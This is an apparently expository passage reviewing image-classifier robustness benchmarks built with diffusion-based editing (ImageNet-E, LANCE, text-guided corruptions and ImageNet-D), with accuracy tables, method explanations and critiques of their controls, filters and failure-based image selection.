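The first row of the table gives each model's accuracy on the source photographs, in percent. The other rows show how many percentage points of accuracy the model loses after each edit. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, and ViT-B and Swin-B are vision transformers. CLIP was trained on images and their captions, and the version tested here had no further training on ImageNet.

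| Edit | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 92.69 | 96.42 | 95.38 | 95.96 | 80.01 |
| Control, λ = 0 | 1.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 4.88 |
| Plainer background, λ = −20 | 7.30 | 3.75 | 5.32 | 4.46 | 11.56 |
| Busier background, λ = 20 | 13.35 | 4.86 | 8.43 | 6.23 | 15.28 |
| Adversarial background | 29.92 | 16.49 | 26.60 | 21.44 | 36.14 |
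| Random background | 13.34 | 6.04 | 10.98 | 8.25 | 20.09 |
| Largest size | 2.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 3.33 |
| 10% of the image | 7.25 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 3.16 | 12.67 |
| 8% of the image | 10.51 | 3.36 | 6.30 | 5.04 | 15.77 |
| 5% of the image | 21.26 | 9.47 | 14.51 | 12.34 | 25.31 |
| 5%, random position | 26.46 | 12.40 | 18.82 | 15.38 | 28.87 |
| Random direction | 25.12 | 13.01 | 14.95 | 12.60 | 21.57 |
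| Average without control | 15.72 | 7.26 | 11.05 | 8.99 | 19.06 |

Models that are more accurate on the source photographs generally lose less accuracy on the edited ones. The smallest average drop in the paper is 4.85 points, for a very large EfficientNet trained on extra images. The type of network matters less than its accuracy. For example, ResNeSt-101, a convolutional network with an attention mechanism, has about the same accuracy as ViT-B and a similar average drop, 10.64 points. Moving a shrunken animal lowers accuracy far less than shrinking it does. ResNet-50 loses 21.26 points when the animal is shrunk and another 5.2 when it is also placed at random.

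The results for plain backgrounds don't fit the original hypothesis well. The 14 networks in the main comparison, excluding CLIP, lose an average of 8.5 points when the background becomes busier and 5.9 when it becomes plainer. One likely reason is that the original background helps the model. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found that putting ImageNet objects on black, white or noisy backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 points. Six models could also name the missing object in 13.3% of images that showed only its background. Another possible reason is that steering in either direction leaves traces, which would not show up in a control without steering.

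In a larger test, Li and colleagues edited 10,919 photographs from 919 classes, including objects other than animals. The average drops were 12.22 points for background changes and 22.21 points for objects that covered 5% of the image, so the effects are not limited to animals.

### What the adversarial background measures

The adversarial setting replaces complexity with a classifier's cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. If p falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30. The program steers the background to increase this loss while the mask keeps the animal unchanged. This setting therefore tests a model on backgrounds designed to mislead, whereas the other settings use backgrounds made or picked without regard to any classifier's errors.

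The classifier that guides the edit is a *surrogate model*, which helps build the test images but is not itself tested. The drop in accuracy therefore also depends on how many weaknesses a tested model shares with the surrogate. A model with different weaknesses could do well here and still fail on backgrounds designed against it. The loss also does not prevent the diffusion model from adding traces of another species beside the labelled animal, in which case an answer scored as wrong would be partly right.

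The adversarial backgrounds are not a true worst case either. Replacing the background with a leopard pattern lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 35.52 points, compared with 29.92 for the adversarial backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues came closer to a worst case by searching through many existing backgrounds for each object. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the model predict the background's class instead. That figure counts an object if any of the many backgrounds succeeded, so it isn't comparable with a drop in accuracy on one edited image per photograph.

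### Which remedies helped

The simplest remedy is to average a model's predictions over ten crops of each image, which needs no retraining. This raised accuracy by 0.69 points on background changes and 1.24 points on size changes.

Changes to the network or its training helped more. ResNet-50 had an average drop of 15.72 points, compared with 12.57 for ResNeSt-50 and 11.82 for a ResNet-50 trained with many standard augmentations. Training ViT-B to reconstruct images from a quarter of their patches before training it to classify reduced its average drop from 11.05 to 9.05 points. AugMix, which mixes several random distortions of each training image, reduced the drop on busier backgrounds from 13.35 to 8.38 points but did not help against adversarial backgrounds.

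Some methods that improve robustness on other benchmarks reduced it on ImageNet-E. Training on stylised images, which encourages a network to rely on shape instead of texture, improved ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.32 but increased its average drop on ImageNet-E from 15.72 to 16.98. Li and colleagues suspect that texture matters when an object is small, and show a case in which the shape-trained network mistook a sea urchin for an acorn. Adversarial training increased the average drop to 18.99.

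They also tried to improve a ResNet-50 by swapping backgrounds during training, using the 8,781 training images that had masks. Its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and its average accuracy on ImageNet-E rose from 83.7% to 85.0%. Since the gain was no larger on the edited images, the network may have become a better classifier overall without depending less on backgrounds. Xiao and colleagues had found a clearer effect on ImageNet-9, where training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original images.

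### Later criticism of the backgrounds

In *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise how ImageNet-E resizes and moves objects. ImageNet-E's tool erases the whole object and generates everything behind it, even the parts that the object will cover again. They argue that this alters regions that should stay the same and often fails to produce a plausible background. Their own tool, Gen4Seg, built to test segmentation models, fills only the area that the object no longer covers.

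Both tools were run on photographs from another dataset, Pascal VOC, and the results were compared with the originals using GradNorm, a score for detecting unfamiliar images. The scores of the images from ImageNet-E's tool overlapped with those of the originals by 83.7% for size changes and 82.6% for position changes, compared with 92.3% and 93.1% for Gen4Seg. GradNorm gives one score for a whole image and can't locate a fault, so the smaller filled area is only a probable explanation of the difference. But the criticism concerns the step for which ImageNet-E has no control. It doesn't affect the complexity settings, which leave the animal in place.

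ImageNet-E is also limited in its range of backgrounds, because steering by complexity controls how busy a background is but not what it shows. Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *ObjectCompose*. They use a text prompt to describe the new background and a mask to protect the object. Their edited images lowered classifiers' accuracy by an average of 13.64 points. An adversarial version, for which the program adjusted both the image during generation and the numerical form of the prompt to fool a classifier, lowered it by an average of 68.71 points.

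Bersch and colleagues place objects from ImageNet-S into scenes that originally contained other objects, ranging from closely related classes to very different ones. Across 35 models, accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the most similar and the most dissimilar pairings. This decline excludes the gap between the original photographs and the most similar pairings, because cutting out and inserting an object may itself reduce accuracy.

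## LANCE and text-guided corruptions: editing photographs by rewriting their captions

A caption can specify details that ImageNet-E's settings cannot, such as a bamboo forest or a yellow swimming cap, and a diffusion model can then try to edit the photograph to match. In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) used a language model to propose such changes and looked for weaknesses in particular classifiers. In *Benchmarking Robustness to Text-Guided Corruptions*, Mofayezi and Medghalchi (2023) instead wrote a fixed list of prompts and used it to compare 24 classifiers.

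### One photograph, one changed word

LANCE stands for Language-guided Counterfactual Image Generation. One of its source photographs has the ImageNet label "dog sled" and shows huskies pulling a sled through snow. LANCE edits it in four steps:

1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the photograph, here as husky dogs pulling a dog sled across a snowy field with people in the background.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption, so that the husky dogs become schnauzers.
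3. The program inverts the photograph into static.
4. The diffusion model runs forward from that static with the new caption. The dogs should change, while the sled, the snow and the people stay as they were.

A ResNet-50 gave "dog sled" a probability of 53% on the original image. On the edited version, its top prediction was "standard schnauzer", and "dog sled" was not in its top five.

The language model is LLaMA-7B. To train it for this job, Prabhu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write about 600 example edits of captions from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The fine-tuned model then produced about 35,000 edited captions for ImageNet photographs, in five types:

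| Part changed | Example | Edited captions |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | huskies → schnauzers | 6,200 |
| Object | wooden table → marble table | 4,800 |
| Background | adding a thunderstorm | 14,100 |
| Adjective | silver cap → yellow cap | 7,100 |
| Domain | photo → sculpture | 3,400 |

### Keeping the rest of the picture

LANCE strengthens the caption's influence by a factor of 7.5, which also enlarges the errors of inversion:

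combined prediction = p(empty) + 7.5 · (p(caption) − p(empty))

Here p is the noise that the network predicts with the caption or with an empty one. To correct the resulting drift, LANCE uses an existing method called *null-text inversion*. The program first goes from the photograph to static with little exaggeration and records every intermediate state z. It then goes back with the full factor of 7.5. In each round k, it adjusts the numbers that represent the empty caption, ∅, to minimise

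‖z(k−1) − S(ẑ(k), ∅(k), c)‖²

where ẑ(k) is the current state, c is the caption and S is one denoising round. When this distance is small, the program is back on the recorded path, so the original caption returns nearly the original photograph.

To edit the image, LANCE swaps the captions and reuses the network's internal records of which word controlled which region and how the regions related to each other. Reusing the record of how regions related in most rounds protects the layout but also blocks large changes, such as new weather. The best share of rounds differs from edit to edit, so LANCE tries six values from 40% to 90%.

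### The filters

The language model sometimes changes the labelled object. In a caption about a hockey puck on a table, it replaced the puck with a basketball. LANCE therefore uses Sentence-BERT, a text-comparison network, to measure how close the changed words are in meaning to the class name, and rejects the edit if they are too close. It also rejects edits that swap a word for a near-synonym.

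Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 edited captions by hand, 100 of each type. The language model had made the requested type of change in 89% of them, ranging from 82% for adjectives to 98% for domains. The text filter caught 98.4% of the edits it should have rejected, and 97.2% of its rejections were correct.

After the diffusion model has made an image, LANCE checks whether the picture changed in the same direction as the caption. CLIP converts both images and both captions into lists of numbers. The program subtracts the original from the edited version in each case and compares the two differences:

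directional similarity = (ΔI · ΔT) / (|ΔI| · |ΔT|)

Here ΔI is the change in the image and ΔT is the change in the text. The result is 1 if the two changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated, and LANCE keeps an edited image only if the result is above a threshold of 0.2. (The paper's printed formula subtracts this quantity from 1, but keeping images above the threshold makes sense only without the subtraction.) The edited image must also match the new caption better than the old one.

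CLIP is therefore a surrogate model in LANCE and also one of the four models tested. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) found that a filter based on CLIP's match between image and prompt removed many generated images that were hard but correctly labelled. LANCE uses a different, directional test, so the effect may differ in size.

### Accuracy on HardImageNet

The source photographs come from HardImageNet, a set of 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers rely heavily on context, such as snow for "ski". Each class has 50 photographs. LANCE produced 781 edited images from these 750 photographs. The table gives the percentage of images that each model classified correctly.

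| Test images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.42 | 56.25 |
| Reconstructions, no edit | 79.86 | 85.42 | 85.24 | 55.90 |
| Random word changes | 78.81 | 81.91 | 85.79 | 50.13 |
| LANCE | 74.01 | 79.00 | 81.18 | 48.27 |
| Drop from original to LANCE | 5.85 | 6.42 | 4.24 | 7.98 |

The reconstructions are photographs that were inverted and regenerated with their captions unchanged. Accuracy barely fell on them, so inversion alone does not cause the accuracy drops on the edited images. But this control can't detect damage that occurs only when the caption changes, and ImageNet-E's control has the same limitation.

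The random word changes are a better check on that damage. A simpler language model replaced one random word in each caption, and the resulting images were nearly as far from the originals as LANCE's (an FID of 51.6, compared with 55.4 for LANCE and 13.6 for the reconstructions). ResNet-50 lost only 1 point on these images and ConvNeXt lost nothing, so for these two models the choice of edit explains most of the drop on LANCE's images. CLIP lost 6.1 points with random changes and 8 with LANCE's, and ViT-B lost 3.5 and 6.4, so their results are weaker evidence about the effect of LANCE's particular edits.

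Each drop is also uncertain by about 4 points either way because there are so few images. The edited images are unevenly spread across classes, from 14 of keyboard space bars to 125 of swimming caps, which were among the hardest classes after editing. Some of the drop may therefore come from hard classes making up a greater share of the edited images. Comparing each edited image with its own original would have avoided this.

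### Which edits matter

To compare the types of edit, Prabhu and colleagues used the model's probability for the correct class instead of its accuracy:

Δp = |p(correct class in original) − p(correct class in edited image)|

Background edits changed this probability most, followed by changes of domain, and ResNet-50 was the most sensitive of the four models. Δp ignores the sign of the change, so an edit that helps the model counts as much as one that harms it. In one example, ResNet-50 gave the correct answer, "horizontal bar", a probability of 68% for a photograph of a boy hanging from a metal bar on an ordinary playground. When the playground was made snowy, the probability fell to 14% and the model's first choice was "ski".

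LANCE also groups similar edits within a class and looks for the groups with the highest average Δp. For ResNet-50, changing the colour of a howler monkey's surroundings shifted the probability of "howler monkey" by an average of 40 percentage points. In one example, orange leaves reduced it from 99% to 23%. Changing a car to a bus shifted the probability of "seat belt" by 31 points, although the vehicle is barely visible in these pictures. Turning photographs of sunglasses into paintings shifted the probability of "sunglasses" by 18 points.

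The researchers then applied the painting edit to all 15 classes. ResNet-50's accuracy fell in 14 of them, by between 2 and 22 points, and rose slightly for baseball players. The result for sunglasses is hard to interpret because ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses". On one photograph of a man wearing a pair, ResNet-50 gave the two classes 42% and 41%, so a tiny shift could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

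### The breed of dog

The best-known finding is that changing the breed of the dogs pulling a sled can change ResNet-50's answer from "dog sled" to the name of the breed. When Pomeranians replaced the huskies, it answered "Pomeranian" with a probability of 99.7%. The same thing happened with real sled dogs. When malamutes replaced huskies in one photograph, the probability of "dog sled" fell from 53% to 6%, and the answer became "malamute", at 86%. To explain the result for schnauzers, Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few of them pulled sleds in the training photographs.

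At least part of this has a simpler explanation. Malamutes, Samoyeds and schnauzers are themselves ImageNet classes, so "malamute" is a true description of a picture of malamutes pulling a sled. ImageNet allows only one label per photograph, and the classifier's probabilities must add up to 100%. Making the breed more obvious can therefore take probability away from "dog sled" even if the network detects the sled as well as before. An edit that changed the sled's passengers to something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes would better separate the two explanations.

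Top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the model's five most probable classes, allows for some of this competition. The four models lost 2.6 to 3.6 points on LANCE by this measure, compared with 4.2 to 8.0 when only the first answer counted. "Dog sled" was still the second most probable class for the malamute picture. It had dropped out of the top five for the schnauzer picture, which is stronger evidence that the prediction really depends on the breed.

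### What people thought of the edits

For the human study, 15 people from outside the project judged a random sample of 50 edited images, ten of each type. They saw each image next to its original, with both captions and the label. They rated from 1 to 5 how realistic it looked, how well it showed the requested edit, and how well the rest of the picture had survived. They also marked whether the original label was still plausible. Prabhu and colleagues report these averages:

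| | Subject | Object | Adjective | Domain | Background | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Requested edit visible | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Rest of picture preserved | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Label still plausible (%) | 97 | 94 | 99 | 93 | 93 | 95 |

Background edits have the lowest scores for both the edit and the rest of the picture, partly because the diffusion model sometimes changed the wrong region. The classifiers were also most sensitive to these edits, so the study measured its largest effect on its least accurate images. Even with 95% of labels judged correct, the other 5% matter because the accuracy drops are only 4 to 8 points. The true share of wrong labels could be higher, since people who have seen the original and its label may accept a doubtful picture more readily than someone who sees only the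 edit.

The respondents also flagged about 2% of the images as objectionable. Most of these showed stereotypes from the diffusion model. Changing "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, for example, made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender, and changing "people" to "athletes" changed someone's apparent race. The researchers then inspected the whole set and removed eight more images.

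### How edits go wrong

Prabhu and colleagues list five common failures. The most serious for a benchmark is removing the labelled object. One photograph labelled "space bar" shows a typewriter on a stack of books. The language model changed "typewriter" to "stapler" in the caption, and the classifier was penalized for not finding a space bar in the edited image. Sentence-BERT could not prevent this because it compares the meanings of phrases and does not check which parts an object has.

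Other edits contradict the label without removing the object. A purple monkey in a tree may still have the shape of a howler monkey, but howler monkeys are black, reddish or blond. ResNet-50's probability for the correct class fell from 98% to 24% on this picture, though a zoologist might also hesitate to call the animal a howler monkey.

An edit can also change several attributes at once. For a photograph labeled "miniskirt", the new caption described a middle-aged woman instead of a woman. The diffusion model changed her clothes as well as her age, and the probability of "miniskirt" fell from 99% to 9%. This drop therefore doesn't show that the classifier depends on age, and Prabhu and colleagues accept that such a picture is not strictly a counterfactual.

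The remaining failures are poor images, such as a person with a cropped limb, and meaningless edits. For example, changing "photo" to "video" in a caption has no visible effect on a still picture, and ResNet-50's prediction barely changed. Meaningless edits make a model look more robust than it is, while the other failures usually make it look less robust.

Malik and colleagues argue that the editing method often changes the whole scene, including the object, because it does not firmly separate the object from its background. They also note that each edit takes several attempts, from which the most faithful must be chosen. LANCE automates that choice, but the scores for background edits suggest that its filters do not fully solve the problem.

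### A fixed list of prompts

Mofayezi and Medghalchi use the same inversion method but write the edits themselves. A prompt that suits one object can be absurd for another, for example a metal texture on a rabbit. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, so they used this hierarchy to sort the classes into nine groups: animals, plants, people, vehicles, furniture, tools, food, structures and landscapes. Each group has its own prompts in up to five domains:

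- Drawing: watercolours, pencil and crayon sketches, or the style of Monet, for all groups.
- Weather: snow, fog and rain for all groups, and ice for animals.
- Colour: any colour name, for all groups.
- Texture: metal or wood for furniture and tools, and wood, glass, brick or gold for structures.
- Context: for instance, animals on water, vehicles on the moon, or food on a cloth.

The paper's test used 1,000 photographs, ten from each chosen class, with one random prompt from each suitable domain. The paper reports no human check of the edited images and no test on unedited reconstructions. It claims that a prompt that doesn't work leaves the photograph undamaged, but gives no measurements to support this. If the claim is true, failed edits would make the classifiers look more robust.

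The table shows six of the 24 models. ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101 and ConvNeXt-B are convolutional networks, and the others are transformers. The last column is the average accuracy over the five domains divided by the accuracy on the original photographs, calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Original | Colour | Context | Drawing | Weather | Texture | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
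| ResNet-50 | 73.3 | 55.0 | 60.7 | 40.0 | 58.1 | 50.3 | 72% |
| ViT-B/32 | 74.1 | 57.8 | 64.5 | 48.3 | 60.6 | 55.1 | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.2 | 61.1 | 69.3 | 50.1 | 67.4 | 56.6 | 76% |
| ResNeXt-101 (64×4d) | 81.2 | 65.7 | 70.5 | 52.0 | 68.2 | 64.9 | 79% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 82.1 | 65.7 | 72.4 | 50.8 | 69.3 | 63.1 | 78% |
| Swin-B | 82.5 | 63.7 | 66.5 | 47.7 | 66.9 | 60.3 | 74% |

Drawings were the hardest domain for all 24 models. The order of the other domains is less certain because they do not cover the same objects. Texture prompts exist only for furniture, tools and structures, and context prompts leave out furniture, structures and landscapes. The paper gives a single accuracy for all the original photographs, so a low texture score could partly mean that chairs and hammers are hard to classify even in unedited photographs.

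### Convolutional networks and transformers

Mofayezi and Medghalchi concluded that convolutional networks are more robust than transformers. The results for the strongest models support this. Swin-B has the highest accuracy in the table on the original images, but ConvNeXt-B beats it in every edited domain, by nearly 6 points in the context domain.

Among weaker models the result is reversed. ViT-B/32 has an original accuracy only 0.8 points higher than ResNet-50's, but beats it in all five domains, including by 8.3 points on drawings. It also beats DenseNet-201, a convolutional network with a higher original accuracy (75.2%), in all five. The conclusion therefore depends on which models one compares. It also conflicts with *CNS-Bench*, where Dünkel and colleagues found state-space models, a newer kind of network, more robust than both transformers and convolutional networks.

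Differences in training may also have affected the comparison. ResNet-101 is 6.2 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on the original photographs. Extra layers usually produce a smaller gap, so the two models may have had different training recipes. Li and colleagues had shown on ImageNet-E that a better recipe alone can make a ResNet-50 considerably more robust.

The data augmentation tests are cleaner because the architecture stays the same. AugMix raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.6% on the original photographs and from 40.0% to 48.0% on drawings. Training on stylised images lowered accuracy on the originals to 71.5% but raised it on all five edited domains, including drawings, where it reached 43.6%. The two versions were about equally robust, keeping 76% and 77% of their original accuracy.

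Stylised training made ResNet-50 less robust on ImageNet-E, possibly because texture matters more for small objects. These prompts don't shrink the object, and many of them change its colours or surface, which should favour a network that relies on shape.

### Finding faults or ranking models

LANCE is better suited to finding possible flaws in a single model. It can produce edits, such as changing a dog's breed, that nobody would have thought to put on a fixed list. Graduate students in the Hoffman Lab at Georgia Tech develop LANCE, and the lab offers it as a tool for others to use with their own models and data. *Reinforcing Pre-trained Models Using Counterfactual Images* (2024) builds on the same framework and aims to strengthen classifiers as well as test them.

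LANCE makes its test images without using the model being tested, although Prabhu and colleagues contrast it with fixed benchmarks that are not designed for any particular model. The published algorithm lists the model as an input, but no step uses it, and the paper tests all four models on the same 781 edits. Only the later analysis, which looks for the groups of edits that most changed a model's answers, is specific to that model.

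Such a group needs further investigation. Prabhu and colleagues caution that single examples need checking across a class before anyone calls them a bias. For the dog sleds, one could test the model on real photographs of malamute teams to see whether it still misses the sled. The 15 classes are also a poor basis for ranking models in general, since they were deliberately chosen as cases where context misleads classifiers.

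Mofayezi and Medghalchi's benchmark covers about 100 classes and applies the same kinds of edit to each, so its averages are more useful for comparing models. But ten photographs per class are too few to find a fault in one class, and the 100 photographs behind its separate results for animals are too few to settle small differences between models. Its average over "context" also combines plausible edits, such as deserts, with implausible ones, such as cars on Mars.

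Neither method controls the strength of an edit. A caption either mentions snow or doesn't, so a tester can learn that a classifier fails on a snowy playground, but not how much snow causes the failure. Dünkel and colleagues point out that adding a phrase to a prompt can also rearrange the picture.

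## ImageNet-D: generated objects with unusual backgrounds, textures and materials

ImageNet-D is a test set of 4,835 generated images, each showing an everyday object with an unusual background, texture or material, such as a bench in a swimming pool. A diffusion model made every image from a text prompt, whereas ImageNet-E and LANCE start from real photographs. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) generated a much larger pool of images and kept only those that four existing models all misclassified. Rusak and colleagues (2022) used the same name for an unrelated dataset, which tests ImageNet models on six domains, including paintings, clip art and sketches.

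### Generating the pool

Zhang and colleagues used the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs of objects in odd positions. They paired every class with each background, texture and material they took from Broden, a dataset of labelled visual concepts. The last two columns of the table give the number of pairs and the number of images in the final test set.

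| Attribute | Options | Example prompt | Pairs | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 468 | A backpack in the wheat field | 52,884 | 3,764 |
| Texture | 47 | A knitted backpack | 5,311 | 498 |
| Material | 32 | A backpack made of leather | 3,616 | 573 |

Stable Diffusion 2.1, a publicly available text-to-image model, generated the images. The label of each one is the class named in its prompt.

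Each prompt names only one unusual attribute, but nothing keeps the rest of the picture the same, so the images are not counterfactuals.

### Keeping only the failures

The four surrogate models were an ordinary ResNet-50 and three versions of CLIP, with the image encoders ViT-L/14, ViT-L/14-336px (a higher-resolution version of the same network) and ResNet-50. Zhang and colleagues call an image a *shared failure* if several models all misclassify it. They kept only the shared failures of these four models.

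Before this selection, the images were easy. CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.79% of the images with unusual backgrounds, 94.02% of those with unusual textures and 93.75% of those with unusual materials. Its accuracy was only 74.64% on ImageNet photographs and 66.91% on ObjectNet. On the images that survived the selection, its accuracy is zero by construction. The 25 models that Zhang and colleagues tested on the final set scored between 14 and 60 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. (The paper's text puts every drop above 16 points, but its full table includes one of 13.93.)

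The low scores therefore come more from how the images were selected than from how realistic they are or how strange their settings are. Suppose two models each misclassify 50 of 1,000 images, and 40 of those images are the same for both. Both models are 95% accurate. If a tester keeps only the 50 images that the first model got wrong, the second model's accuracy falls to 20%, although no image has changed.

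ImageNet-D includes only images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified, so it contains at most 4.2% of the background images in the pool, 6.0% of the texture images and 6.3% of the material images. Accuracy on this small subset can't be used to estimate how often a model would fail on a new picture, such as one of a bench in a swimming pool.

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy on the whole pool only for CLIP ViT-L/14 and include no control images of the same objects in ordinary settings. Other researchers who want to measure the effect of the settings would probably have to generate a new pool, because the copy of the dataset that user zcs15 uploaded to Hugging Face has no separate folder for the discarded images.

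Generated objects may be easy to classify because image generators tend to draw typical examples. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) gives some support for this. In its experiments, ResNet-50 networks trained on generated images were much more accurate on new images from the same generator than on real photographs, which suggests that the generated classes are easier to tell apart. But the gap was smallest for Stable Diffusion 2.1, with 51.6% accuracy on generated images and 30.5% on real ones. The comparison with ImageNet-D is also indirect, because CLIP was not trained specifically on generated images.

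### Do the failures transfer to other models?

A test set of images that one model gets wrong is of little use if other models get them right. Zhang and colleagues therefore built test sets from images that every surrogate model got wrong, using between one and eight surrogates. They tested these sets on three models not used in the selection: CLIP ViT-B/16 and two chatbots that accept images, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. The three models scored lower as the number of surrogates increased. The decline slowed after four surrogates, the number they chose for ImageNet-D.

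This is the expected result if some images are hard for most models. When eight networks misclassify an image, the cause is probably a general difficulty rather than a quirk of one network. However, mislabeled images would produce the same trend, since every good model fails on them.

Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs. The table gives the three models' accuracy, in percent, on all the photographs, the selected photographs and ImageNet-D.

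| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 11.09 | 21.90 |
| LLaVA | 79.32 | 41.43 | 49.65 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77 | 65.22 | 71.96 |

They conclude that generated images are about as good as natural ones at revealing failures in new models, and cheaper to collect. In the same comparison, the selected photographs were harder than ImageNet-D for all three models, so selection can produce the whole drop without generated images or unusual materials. Some of those photographs may be mislabeled, however.

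For the same reason, it means little that models score lower on ImageNet-D than on ObjectNet, which still includes its easy images. Zhang and colleagues point out that each ObjectNet image changes several attributes at once and ImageNet-D only one, but this does not make the scores comparable. The drops are also not comparable with the 4 to 8 points that models lost on LANCE, whose filters check the edits and do not select images that classifiers get wrong.

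### Accuracy of ordinary classifiers

The table shows seven of the 20 classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested. The first four were trained on labelled images, and the other three are versions of CLIP. All figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Model | ImageNet | Background | Texture | Material | All of ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 60.86 | 9.94 | 10.84 | 13.79 | 10.49 |
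| ResNet-101 | 67.66 | 12.38 | 13.65 | 13.44 | 12.64 |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69.06 | 8.69 | 11.24 | 11.17 | 9.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.14 | 10.49 | 16.87 | 17.63 | 12.00 |
| CLIP ResNet-101 | 62.48 | 21.47 | 21.29 | 25.83 | 21.96 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.06 | 18.73 | 33.33 | 30.37 | 21.61 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95 | 20.64 | 22.89 | 29.32 | 21.90 |

The ImageNet figures are lower than usual, presumably because they cover only the 113 shared classes. The overall ImageNet-D score depends mostly on the background images, which make up 78% of the set. The texture and material sets have about 500 images each, so their scores are uncertain by roughly ±3 points for the weaker models and ±4 for the CLIP models.

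Zhang and colleagues report that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet also score higher on ImageNet-D. The models in this table follow that trend only loosely. Wide ResNet-50 is 8 points more accurate than VGG-16 on ImageNet but slightly less accurate on ImageNet-D, and the three CLIP models score almost the same. In a separate comparison, replacing a vision transformer with a Swin or ConvNeXt network improved accuracy on backgrounds but slightly reduced it on textures and materials. Pretraining a ConvNeXt on a larger set of images improved accuracy on all three.

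The choice of surrogates may distort the ranking. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested 18 language models on sets of this kind and found that selecting examples by model failure made the tests harder and affected the ranking. When people wrote examples to defeat a particular model, that model's score also seemed to fall disproportionately. Three of ImageNet-D's four surrogates are versions of CLIP. The other CLIP models still scored about 10 points higher than most of the other classifiers, but their lead might have been wider if the images had been selected without CLIP.

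Some of the selected failures depend on one particular training run. Zhang and colleagues list a ResNet-50 at 10.22% accuracy on ImageNet-D, although their ResNet-50 surrogate must score zero. The two are presumably separately trained copies of the same network. If so, retraining alone was enough to classify a tenth of the images correctly. Four training methods that improve ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C did not raise its accuracy on ImageNet-D.

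### What misleads the models

Some errors come from the unusual attribute. CLIP ViT-L/14 identified the bench in the swimming pool as "swimming trunks" and a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket. Zhang and colleagues also used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to a test image. In their examples, the search returned photographs with a similar background, or of objects that belong in such a background, instead of the same object. They don't report how common such cases are.

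A training experiment suggests that the gap between real and synthetic images is a further cause. Zhang and colleagues trained a partly trained ResNet-18 for ten more rounds on ImageNet alone, on ImageNet plus 111,098 more ImageNet photographs, or on ImageNet plus the same number of generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly. The table gives the network's accuracy in percent.

| Extra training images | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
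|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68 | 21.51 | 8.60 |
| ImageNet photographs | 59.78 | 24.78 | 10.40 |
| Easy generated images | 56.56 | 26.12 | 27.86 |

Compared with training on ImageNet photographs, training on easy images from the same generator raised accuracy on the hard images in ImageNet-D by 17.5 points, more than tripling it. The gain was only 1.3 points on ObjectNet, which consists of real, unusual photographs. Most of the improvement therefore seems specific to this generator or to the particular backgrounds and materials in its prompts. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the small gain on ObjectNet as a sign that generated images can make models more robust.

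### The human check

Because selecting failures also tends to keep mislabelled images, the test set needs a careful human check. Graduate students first went through the images. Zhang and colleagues then recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers saw the name of the class, a short definition and the image, and answered two yes-or-no questions:

1. Can you recognise the object in the image, even if its background, texture, material or style is rare?
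2. Can the object in the image be used as the named object?

An image counted as valid if the worker could recognise the labelled object or thought the object shown could serve the same purpose. This rule makes sense for a ladle made of a strange material, which may look wrong but still work as a ladle. It could also allow a coffee mug to pass as a "measuring cup", since a mug can be used to measure flour.

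Each worker practised on two images and then judged up to 20. The tasks contained hidden checks: an easy image of the right class, an image of a different class, and two images that appeared twice. Zhang and colleagues discarded all answers from a task if the worker failed any check. In total, 679 workers passed and completed 1,540 tasks, with an agreement of 91.09%.

That figure comes from a sample of ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues asked ten workers about each image. Covering the whole set would have required 48,350 answers, but their 1,540 tasks of up to 20 images could yield at most 30,800. The paper doesn't define "agreement". If it means the share of images whose labels the workers accepted, about 9% of the labels are doubtful, or some 430 across the whole set. That is too few to explain why ordinary classifiers get about 80 to 90% of the images wrong, but it could explain up to a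 third of the best chatbot's errors on the same images.

As in LANCE's human study, people saw each image with its label, which may have made them more likely to accept doubtful images. Zhang and colleagues write that people can easily recognise the main objects, but the check did not measure whether people could name them without the label.

### Two options for chatbots

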